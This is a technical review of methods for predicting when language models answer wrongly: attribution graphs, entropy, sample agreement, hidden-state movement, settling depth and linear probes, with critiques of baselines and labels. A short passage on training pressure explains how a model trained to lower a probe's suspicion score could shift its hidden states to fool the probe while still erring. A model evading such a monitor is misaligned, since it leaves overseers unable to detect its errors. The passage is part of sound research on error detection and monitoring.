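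But these findings are not independent, and several could follow from the graphs of correct answers having more edges. If each pair of nodes has a 10% chance of an edge, the share of groups of three nodes with no edges between them is 0.9³, or 73%. At 20%, it falls to 0.8³, or 51%. Extra edges also make long paths easier to form. The number of edges depends on the program's rule for discarding weak ones, which Guo and colleagues don't give.

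Answer length could explain part of the pattern. A longer answer adds nodes, which tends to lengthen the longest path and lower the maximum PageRank. But length alone is unlikely to explain all the differences, because a longer answer would normally lower the density too, and the correct answers' graphs were denser.

Guo and colleagues trained a graph neural network to detect errors. This kind of network repeatedly updates each node's vector using its neighbours, then combines the vectors into one prediction. They used 500 graphs from each collection for training and validation and 500 for testing. As a baseline, they asked Llama whether its answer was correct and predicted that it was if "Yes" was more probable than "No".

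The network's average accuracy was 11.5% higher, but three features of the comparison make this hard to interpret:

- It isn't clear whether 11.5% means percentage points. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues describe a rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%, after they changed the model's attention, as a 9% improvement, which is a relative figure. If the baseline were right 60% of the time, a relative gain of 11.5% would be about 7 points.
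- The network learned from labelled answers, while the baseline used a fixed threshold. A model that answered "Yes" every time would be right on exactly half of the balanced test set, even if the probability of "Yes" was usually higher for correct answers. AUROC would have measured that ranking.
- The network can measure answer length. Each node's vector records whether the token belongs to the question, the documents or the answer, and the network adds up the vectors of all the nodes, so it could learn to count answer tokens.

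In a further analysis of 667 questions with both helpful and misleading passages, a question's tokens influenced one another more when the model answered correctly, especially in the first eight layers. When it answered wrongly, more of the influence went from the question to answer tokens that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues think the model copied text that looked relevant without understanding the question.

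*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reports what seems to be the opposite result. Hallucinated fragments depended more on what the model had already written and less on the supplied documents. The two results may be compatible because the studies define errors differently. An answer copied from a misleading passage is wrong but faithful to the documents, so it would not count as a hallucination in the second study.

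### Questions about images

Damianos and colleagues trained transcoders on 500 million tokens for Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They first checked that the graphs reflect whether an image is relevant. When they paired questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with unrelated images, the graphs showed almost no connection from the image to the answer.

The test questions came from HaloQuest, a collection meant to provoke hallucinations. Some questions have false premises, for example a question about the colour of a dog's collar when the picture contains no dog. GPT-5 labelled 50 of Gemma's answers as correct and 100 as hallucinated.

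| Average | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between a path's ends, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Strongest feature's share of activation | 0.0502 | 0.0531 |

The last three differences are statistically significant but small. The entropy here measures how evenly activation is spread over the features, not uncertainty about the next token. About 42 equally active features would give an entropy of 3.748, and about 41 would give 3.705.

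A logistic regression on all five statistics had an AUROC of 0.68. With so few answers, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The random classifier scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.50, which also shows how noisy the test is. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim to beat detectors based on the output.

Token distance contributed most to the classifier's predictions, but it could easily reflect answer length, because tokens later in an answer are further from the image and the question. The paper reports no baseline based on length.

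Word choice could also affect the activation statistics. In captions of other images, rare tokens activated an average of 49 features per layer, while common tokens activated 35. So hallucinated answers might have lower entropy because they contain more common words.

### Path length, concentration and activation

The studies use similar terms for different measurements. The table gives each definition, followed by the result.

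| | Code | Retrieved documents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | Shortest path from a text token to an output token; no separate result | Longest directed path between tokens; longer for correct answers | Mean number of nodes per path; almost equal |
| Concentration | Highest degree and betweenness centrality; no separate result | Highest PageRank of any token; lower for correct answers | Strongest feature's share of activation; slightly lower for correct answers |
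| Activation | Number of active features; differs between correct and wrong lines | Share of activity in the middle layers; higher for correct answers | Entropy of activation over features; slightly higher for correct answers |

The studies that reported a result for path length each measured it differently. The longest-path finding fits the earlier prediction that a model makes errors by compressing several steps into one, and goes against the opposite prediction based on question difficulty. The image study doesn't contradict this finding, because a path of three nodes has only two edges, and the mean over many short paths could stay the same even if the longest one changed.

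The evidence on the shortest path is only indirect. Removing it from CRV along with all the other topological statistics hardly lowered the AUROC on arithmetic, and He and colleagues didn't test it separately. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (2026) uses a mean shortest path to detect hallucinated answers from retrieved documents, but its graph connects points whose hidden states are similar, so a short path indicates similar representations rather than direct influence.

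When answers were wrong, the retrieval study found influence more concentrated over tokens, and the image study found activation more concentrated over features. These are different measures, and the difference in the image study was tiny. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) offers some support from attention graphs. It reports bottlenecks in information flow during hallucinations in three model families, although the graph statistics that revealed them differed between families.

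There is also evidence that a model can rely on the relevant parts of its input and still answer wrongly. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing one at a time. The questions listed facts to combine, along with distracting ones. In 69 wrong answers and 286 correct ones, the model's choice depended mainly on the relevant facts. A detector that flagged answers for relying on the distracting facts would have missed these errors.

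### Sampling, labels, length and question type

Balancing correct and wrong answers doesn't change the AUROC if researchers choose at random within each group. But Guo and colleagues took the first 500 of each in order of file name. If the names group questions by type, they would have had to go further down the list to find 500 of the rarer kind of answer, and so would have included different types of questions. MuSiQue's identifiers, for example, begin with the number of reasoning steps. If the file names used these identifiers and correct answers were rarer, the correct group would contain more questions with many steps, which could produce longer paths.

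Machine labels are a problem for all three studies. None reports how often people agreed with the judge, and on arithmetic the judge's agreement with people was only modestly better than chance before filtering. A judge biased toward detailed answers would mark more long ones as correct, and a graph statistic that reflects length would then predict the judge's labels because of that bias. Unit tests could check the labels for the Python code, and the reference answers supplied with the three question collections could check the labels for retrieval.

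Text length could affect each study differently. In code, wrong lines have more text before them because of the labelling rule. In the image study, correct answers have longer token distances, which suggests that the answers themselves may be longer. Guo and colleagues don't report answer lengths, but one of their examples shows how errors might be shorter. Llama answered "Not mentioned" when asked when Allied troops landed in a region, although the documents named the invasion. The judge counts a refusal like this as an error, and it can need fewer steps than a full answer.

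Question type matters most for the image study, because the correct response to a false premise rejects it, while a hallucinated response describes something that isn't in the image. The graphs could differ because the two responses use different words and draw on different parts of the prompt. Comparing several answers to the same question would control for the question, but not for this difference in wording. Controlling for wording would require questions whose correct and wrong answers have the same form, such as what colour a collar in the picture is.

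## Cheaper measurements: output entropy, change across layers and linear probes

The studies of code, retrieved documents and images used weak baselines. How much this matters depends on how well signals that take less compute predict errors. Some of these signals require only the text or the token probabilities, and others require hidden states, but none requires a transcoder or a graph.

### Token probabilities

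Researchers combine a model's token probabilities in several ways. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its sequence probability is their product, 0.36. Extra tokens can only lower the product, so long answers tend to get low scores. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities:

exp(−(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.5) / 3) ≈ 1.41

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token in its output a probability of 1. Mean token entropy also averages over tokens, but it includes the probabilities of the alternatives the model didn't choose.

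Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, using three older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Sequence probability had one of the highest average AUROCs, close to scores that require extra samples or a second model. No score did well everywhere, and for a given model, the rankings of the scores on different tasks had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When Llama 2 13B worked from supplied documents, the best signal was the number of tokens in its response, with an AUROC of 0.75.

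Entropy at the tokens of the final answer can be especially unreliable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight open models on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. The AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the benchmark. If a model reasons at length first, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the answer token's probability may show only how strongly the reasoning determined it.

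The signal may also change direction when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Qwen3 8B can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi fitted a classifier to six signals and found that a high log probability for the answer counted towards correctness without reasoning (a coefficient of +0.129) and against it with reasoning (−0.176). But the six signals overlap, so one can get a negative coefficient even if it predicts correctness by itself. The AUROC of the log probability alone in each mode would be better evidence.

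Tracking entropy through the reasoning doesn't seem to predict correctness better than measuring it at the end. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) repeated an earlier study of whether solutions are more often correct when entropy falls at every step. After adjustment for length, they were in six of eight settings. But in all eight, entropy at the last step ranked solutions better than whether entropy had fallen at every step.

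### Agreement between samples

If a model answers 12 in six of eight attempts and 15 in the other two, the entropy over its answers is 0.56 nats. If all eight answers are the same, the entropy is zero. In Althoubi's comparison, this measure was much steadier across the eight models than answer-token entropy, with average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88. It requires only the model's text, but generating eight answers takes about eight times as much computation as generating one. Response length, which requires no extra computation, scored between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.52 and 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

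Agreement among sampled answers can predict correctness much less well when the model is small. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B without written reasoning, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another.

Reasoning makes agreement slightly less informative because it makes wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Althoubi calculated that two wrong answers from Qwen3 8B to the same problem had a 0.38 chance of matching without reasoning and a 0.51 chance with it. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 with reasoning, but agreement remained a strong signal.

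On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit every signal. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows the answer to a share K of the questions, and the highest possible AUROC is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

ceiling = K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a

The first term is the share of correct answers that were not guesses. The second covers lucky guesses, which count half because no signal can distinguish them from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 38.6% of one set of four-option science questions correctly. By this calculation, it answered 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.735. The observed AUROC of 0.605 is therefore better than it looks. The same ceiling would apply to graph statistics.

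### Movement of the hidden state

The route a hidden state takes through the layers may differ between right and wrong answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, measure this route without any labelled answers. At each layer ℓ they average the hidden states of all the output tokens, giving one vector h̄(ℓ). They then compute the size and angle of each move:

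M(ℓ) = ‖h̄(ℓ+1) − h̄(ℓ)‖

A(ℓ) = angle between h̄(ℓ) and h̄(ℓ+1)

The simpler of their two scores divides these by the distance M* and the angle A* between the first vector and the last, then averages over the L moves:

CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [M(ℓ)/M* − A(ℓ)/A*]

Suppose the average hidden state in a two-layer model goes from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2). The moves have lengths of 1 and 1.41, the straight-line distance from start to end is 2.24, and each move turns the vector by 45°. The score is ½(2.41/2.24 − 1) ≈ 0.04. If the middle point were (2, 2), the angles would be the same but the path would be longer, raising the score to 0.45. Wang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have longer paths and smaller angles.

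Their other score, CoE-C, treats each move as an arrow of length M(ℓ) pointing at angle A(ℓ), averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

CoE-C = |(1/L) Σ M(ℓ) e^(iA(ℓ))|

Adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves this score unchanged. The score therefore penalises uneven turning rather than turning itself, although Wang and colleagues present it as a steadier version of CoE-R. It also does not divide by M*, so it depends on the overall size of the hidden states.

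Across seven models, CoE-C averaged an AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for entropy. On reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension, CoE-C scored 0.64 to 0.65 and entropy scored 0.55 to 0.59. CoE-R was less stable and fell to 0.38 on mathematics with one model. Response length was not among the ten competing methods, but it could affect these scores because averaging over more tokens tends to cancel out differences between tokens.

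Bi, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Kinetics*, adapted the idea to reasoning models. They average the hidden states over the reasoning tokens only, leaving out the final answer, and combine three terms:

E = Σ (τ(ℓ) + κ(ℓ)) − γH

Here τ is the size of a move between layers, κ is the size of the difference between one move and the next, H is the output entropy, and γ is a constant that puts entropy on a similar scale. The movement terms are divided by the distance between the first and last layers. Bi and colleagues compare E to the energy of a particle in a force field, but only as an analogy.

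The table gives AUROCs for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Score | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TheoremQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| CoE-R | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| CoE-C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| CoT-Kinetics | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

CoT-Kinetics clearly improves on entropy only on GSM8K. There, the two movement terms alone reach 0.75, so entropy adds little. Both Chain-of-Embedding scores are worse than entropy on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, both for this model and for the three others in the main comparison. A γ large enough for entropy to outweigh the movement terms would explain why CoT-Kinetics and entropy scored almost the same in He and colleagues' tests on code.

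### The layer at which a prediction settles

Another measure of how far a computation travels is the layer at which the next-token prediction stops changing much. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, multiply the hidden state at every layer by the model's final matrix, as if the model ended there. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a next-token distribution p(ℓ) for each layer. They compare it with the final distribution p(L) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

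D(ℓ) = H(½p(L) + ½p(ℓ)) − ½H(p(L)) − ½H(p(ℓ))

D is zero if the two distributions are the same. The settling depth is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in a response. In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while tokens after an equals sign settled late.

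Across eight model settings and four sets of mathematics and science questions, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with 0.57 for negative entropy and 0.59 for shortness. In one setting, the ratio's correlation was −0.66. Chen and colleagues calculated these correlations after sorting responses into five groups by score and averaging accuracy within each group. This can make a weak signal look strong. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54% in equal steps across the groups, the correlation would be 1, but the group number would have an AUROC of only 0.52.

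Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose among several responses to one question. After generating a short opening of each response, they dropped those with low ratios, then combined the answers from the rest. This matched or beat the accuracy of a vote over all the responses with about half the computation, although a vote over a random half might also lose little accuracy.

The result depends on how settling is defined. Chen and colleagues count a token as settled once its distribution comes close to the final one, even if it later moves away. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) is stricter and requires the top token to match the final one from that layer onward. Both rules rely on the logit lens, which often can't decode early layers (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). A prediction might therefore seem unsettled only because the model still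 represents it in a form that the final matrix can't use.

A token can settle late without having a long path in the attribution graph. For example, it could settle in layer 34 because one feature there has a strong edge from the text, which gives a path of only two edges. Still, correct answers had longer routes in Wang and colleagues' study, settled later in most of Chen and colleagues' settings, and had a greater maximum path length in Guo and colleagues' graphs. A shared cause, such as response length or the kind of question, might explain all three results, but no one has compared the measures on the same outputs.

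### Linear probes

An early way to detect errors using a model's own knowledge was to ask it whether its answer was true and use the probability of a positive reply (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Azaria and Mitchell (2023) instead trained a classifier that could predict whether a statement was true from the model's hidden state after the statement. Snyder and colleagues tried training such classifiers on input attributions, attention and activations.

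Later probes predict whether the answers a model reaches partway through its reasoning are correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that often reach an answer, write "wait" and try another approach. They split the reasoning at such words and used a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find the answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a small network, often just a linear probe, to predict these labels from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece.

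For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on harder mathematics problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was above 0.9 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Calibration errors ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 and were mostly below 0.10. Much of the information appeared early in a piece. On the harder mathematics problems, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through and 79% at the end.

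*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* tests a probe that needs only the prompt, using 444 programming tasks and one model, Qwen3 4B. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.881. Some of that could come from prompt length, so the study fits a straight line between length and each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers, then subtracts the part that length predicts. The AUROC falls only to 0.842. Length alone gives 0.657, and more flexible models trained on length do no better.

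The published margin of ±0.008 measures variation between 50 random splits of the same tasks. For new tasks, the margin would be closer to ±0.03, which is still small compared with the lead over length as a predictor. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and subtracting the effect of length doesn't control for difficulty.

Probes can also judge code after the model has written it. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.90 on tasks from the same benchmark, using the hidden state at a single token. Combining many tokens did not consistently improve the result. Finding the faulty line was much harder when correct and incorrect programs were mixed, but among programs already known to be wrong, the best method put a faulty line in its top three 81% of the time. A developer could therefore use one probe to select suspect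 programs and another to decide where to look first.

### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to save computation. Whenever the model reached an intermediate answer, the probe estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and the model stopped if the estimate passed a threshold. This cut the number of generated tokens by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. If the probe were perfectly calibrated, at most 10% of the answers accepted at a threshold of 0.9 would be wrong.

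In principle, the savings could be larger. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) interrupted six reasoning models at regular intervals and sampled 16 answers each time. On average, 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked. A stopping rule can't reliably save all of those tokens, because finding the peak requires knowing the correct answer and seeing the rest of the reasoning.

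A probe could seem to predict correctness when it only detects how long the model has been reasoning. *Settle* (2026) tests for this with a learned stopping score that predicts whether the current answer and all later ones are correct. The score outperformed a predictor based only on the number of tokens so far, both overall and within each of five token ranges. The score therefore contained some information beyond the length of the reasoning, though that information may be about the difficulty of the problem.

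### Streaming detection and repair

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The probe scores each token from its hidden state near the end of the network, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Training small matrices added to the model's layers along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90. This changes the model, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty to keep its behaviour close to the original.

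The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, and they contain many mistakes. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if one entity in five were invented, only about 56% of the flagged entities would be invented. A person agreed with 84% of the labels in a separate sample of 50. The measured AUROC may therefore be a noticeably inaccurate measure of how well the probe detects invented entities.

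Obeso and colleagues also let the system decline to answer when the probe detected a high risk, which made the answers it did give more reliable. They describe this as a proof of concept and say that robust deployment needs further work.

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues used a probe to choose a model's next reasoning step. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, they trained a small transformer on the model's internal states to score candidate steps, so that the model could continue from the best one. They propose the probe as an alternative that needs less compute than process reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade steps.

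Correcting a wrong solution is harder than detecting one. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) had models ask questions about their own partial solutions and trained a probe on the hidden states before and after each question. If the lowest predicted chance of success was 0.6 or less, the model answered one of its questions and rewrote the step. The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate, but the rewrites made correct solutions wrong as often as they fixed wrong ones. For Qwen3 4B without its reasoning mode, accuracy on competition problems went from 86.6% to 85.6%, within the margin of error, while the average output grew from 698 to 1,104 tokens. A correctness probe may therefore be more useful for deciding when to stop, abstain or ask for outside help than for triggering rewrites.

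### Speed and training pressure

| Signal | Extra work for each output | Needs labelled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Almost none | No |
| Agreement between eight samples | Seven more answers | No |
| Chain-of-Embedding | A few vector operations per layer | No |
| Settling depth | Multiplication by the final matrix at every layer | No |
| Linear probe | One weighted sum per token | Yes |

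For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe takes 4,096 multiplications per token, about one two-millionth of the forward pass. Settling depth takes roughly 16 billion, twice as many as the forward pass, because computing it means applying the model's final matrix, which has about 525 million weights, at each of the 31 intermediate layers. A GPU can do much of this in parallel, so the delay may be less than twice the forward pass's time. Computing an attribution graph for every output would still take much longer.

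Developers may also want to use a signal that takes little compute as a training reward, but the signal could then stop predicting errors. If a probe computes a suspicion score σ(w·h + b) from the model's hidden state h, and developers train the model to lower that score, the model could become more accurate, or h could shift in the direction −w while the model makes the same errors. Such a shift would barely affect the output if the later layers and the final matrix were mostly insensitive to that direction. Developers could retrain the probe as the model changes, but they would need newly labelled outputs each time. The probe results above come from models that hadn't been trained to lower their probes' scores, so they can't show whether the scores would still predict errors after such training.

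Further training can also make output confidence misleading. In the study by Li and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning reversed the relationship between a model's initial confidence and its success, so a threshold chosen beforehand would have flagged the wrong problems.

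## What internal signals add once difficulty, length and stated confidence are known

A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 is of little use if you already have a predictor with an AUROC of 0.99. Several studies from 2026 ran the incremental-value test, or something close to it, on hidden states. Their results depend heavily on how well the baseline already predicted errors from the question, the answer's text and length, and the model's confidence.

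### What a strong baseline includes

A signal can appear to predict correctness only because it tracks length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3 8B's solutions to competition problems, and the count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Longer solutions contain more words of every kind, however, and after Althoubi subtracted the part of the count that length predicted, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. CRV's count of active features could have the same problem, since it also grows with every token.

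Difficulty is harder to measure than length. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), Bao, Cui and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other language models that get it wrong. They tested how well signals from a single model tracked this difficulty on 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections. The table gives the rank correlations between each signal and difficulty.

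| Signal from one model | E2H-AMC | HARP | Both, correctly answered problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers to seven rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Solution length | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Token entropy, the usual baseline for internal signals, tracks difficulty worst, so a signal that improves on it may do so only by measuring difficulty better. Controlling for human difficulty ratings doesn't rule this out, because their correlation with difficulty for the models was 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC.

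A model's self-ratings can also improve the baseline, and confidence isn't always the most useful one. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that, after controlling for prompt length, stated confidence added 0.061 to R², the share of variation in correctness that a predictor explains, while the model's rating of effort added 0.097.

Internal signals are also hard to combine with a baseline, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and the baseline may have five. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin describes an early analysis that compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers together with a few baseline features. The baseline features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" predictor was effectively the hidden-state probe alone.

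### Recalled identifiers and multiple-choice questions

Ningzhi Li, Xiaojun Ma and Xiaofei Wang built an unusually broad baseline for *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and must supply its catalogue identifier, such as CWE-79. A response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, but a real identifier for a different weakness counts as correct, so the labels measure fabrication rather than accuracy. The other task consists of four-option multiple-choice questions.

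The baseline has five blocks of information:

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers in the response | The letter chosen |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Lengths of the options and the words they share |
| Text | The whole response | The chosen option |
| Generation | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Probabilities and entropy of the letters, agreement between samples |
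| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | The question and all its options |

The baseline includes stated confidence only for the recall task. It has no separate block for difficulty, but the prompt's text and the agreement between samples should capture some of the difficulty.

Li, Ma and Wang combined the five blocks by stacking. They fitted a logistic regression to each block to get a single score, then fitted another logistic regression to the five scores. To test the hidden state, they added its score as a sixth input and left the other five unchanged. They took the hidden state from about 70% of the way through the layers, at the identifier's tokens or the answer letter. Because each block contributes one score, the thousands of hidden-state values can't outweigh the other blocks by sheer number.

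Li, Ma and Wang trained the second regression only on scores for responses that the first-level models hadn't been trained on. A first-level model that has memorised its training examples scores them almost perfectly, so the second regression would otherwise give that model too much weight. To compute the intervals, they resampled whole prompts 20,000 times and compared the two predictors on the same resamples.

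| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Recall, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

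All four gains are above zero, but the probes with the best standalone scores added the least. On recall, Qwen's baseline reached an AUROC of 0.983 from the identifiers alone. The same identifiers appear in responses to many prompts, so a classifier can memorize which ones are fabricated. A catalogue lookup would find every fabrication without a classifier.

On multiple choice, the chosen letter does not predict correctness (0.488 for Qwen), and almost all of the baseline's predictive power comes from the generation block. That block alone scored 0.826, slightly better than the full baseline. The hidden state's gain for Qwen is 0.023 over that block and 0.029 over the full baseline. Out of 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the detector orders about 85 correctly with the hidden state and 82 or 83 without it.

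The abstract gives gains of about 0.004 for recall and 0.039 for multiple choice, but neither is an average of the main results. The 0.004 matches Llama's recall gain. It also matches the gain of 0.0043 that Li, Ma and Wang found when they repeated Qwen's recall test after turning each identifier into a statement about whether it exists and taking the hidden state from that statement. The 0.039 is Llama's multiple-choice gain after they added the model's full response to the baseline.

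### How a weaker baseline inflates the gain

Including the full response raised Llama's baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 but hardly changed the score with hidden states. The gain from hidden states therefore fell from 0.060 to 0.039, so about a third of what they had seemed to add was already in the text. The response matters for Llama because Llama usually explains its choice, and its median response is 886 characters long. Qwen usually writes only the letter, and its gain stayed at 0.028.

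Removing information from the baseline makes the gain from hidden states larger. When Li, Ma and Wang left out the generation block, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.257, nine times the original figure, even though the complete detector's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that compared a probe only with the text of the question and answer could have reported the larger gain as a success.

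A better probe doesn't necessarily add more to the baseline. Turning identifiers into statements raised the AUROC of the hidden state alone on recall from 0.944 to 0.978, but raised its gain over the baseline by less than 0.003. On multiple choice, logistic regression on Qwen's hidden states gained 0.029, while a small neural network gained only 0.005, with an interval that includes zero. The neural network may have had too little training, since many of its fits hadn't converged.

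The recall baseline is much weaker when it can rely less on remembered identifiers. Li, Ma and Wang divided the identifiers into five groups, tested on one group at a time, and recomputed the labels and hidden states for each group. Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, about the same as on multiple choice. They abandoned a planned stricter test, in which no identifier would appear in both training and test data, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the responses into one group.

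### The first 48 tokens of a solution

Kirin tested whether hidden states predict correctness before a model gives its answer. It used Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on each token. Each question lists facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe takes the hidden states up to the 48th token of the response, and Kirin left out responses that already contained an answer by then. Every response contributes the same number of tokens, so the length so far can't affect the score.

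| Questions | Baseline | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First set, 599 | Token probabilities | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| First set, 599 | Token probabilities, proof depth, prompt length | 0.073 (−0.014 to 0.162) |
| Second set, 1,164 | Token probabilities | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, 1,164 | Token probabilities and six question features | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

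Proof depth, the number of rules the model has to apply, is a good measure of difficulty for these questions. On the second set, adding the question features raised the baseline from 0.530 to 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from the hidden states alone.

The fall from 0.153 to 0.053 overstates the effect of controlling for difficulty, because the method changed too. The larger figures come from the flawed compression described earlier, so 0.153 is just the probe's AUROC minus the baseline's. For the smaller figures, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and then added the baseline features.

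One of the six question features is which option is correct, and a real detector wouldn't have this information. Kirin included it because the hidden states already contained it and the model might do better when a particular option is correct. Including it makes the baseline stronger than any a user could build, so the practical gain might be larger than 0.053.

The test is also too small to settle whether there is a gain, because only 59 of its 735 responses are wrong. The result depended on how the software broke ties when dividing the questions into groups. Over 31 random orders, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

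An earlier test in the same study shows that a token limit can affect which answers are labeled correct. Kirin limited Ouro's solutions to GSM8K problems to 224 tokens. In a rerun on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with that limit. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could extract were correct. Many of the original "errors" were probably solutions that the limit cut off. Adding hidden states to length and confidence improved the AUROC by 0.066 in the original test, but the hidden states may have partly predicted whether the model would finish.

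### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Comparing answers to the same question removes difficulty as a factor. In Kirin's second set, 43 test questions had both right and wrong answers, which made 73 pairs. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them, with an interval of 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%, as expected, since the question features are identical within a pair. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the particular answer.

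The text also contains that information. A simple word-frequency classifier, given the prompt and the same 48 tokens, rated the right answer higher in 75% of the pairs. Over all 237 pairs in the second set, it did slightly better than the probe, with 76% against the probe's 71%.

Both methods seem to detect when the model will answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its response than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Kirin made this comparison after seeing the main result, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, the probe is predicting a kind of length, namely how much the model will write before it answers. That could help stop a bad attempt early. But once the response is complete, the answer's position can be read directly from the text, and it separates right from wrong slightly better than the probe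 does.

The same comparison showed no clear signal on GSM8K, where the probe rated the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, or on another version of Ouro, where it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include 50%. On GSM8K, right and wrong answers also came at similar points in the response, which is consistent with the probe detecting timing.

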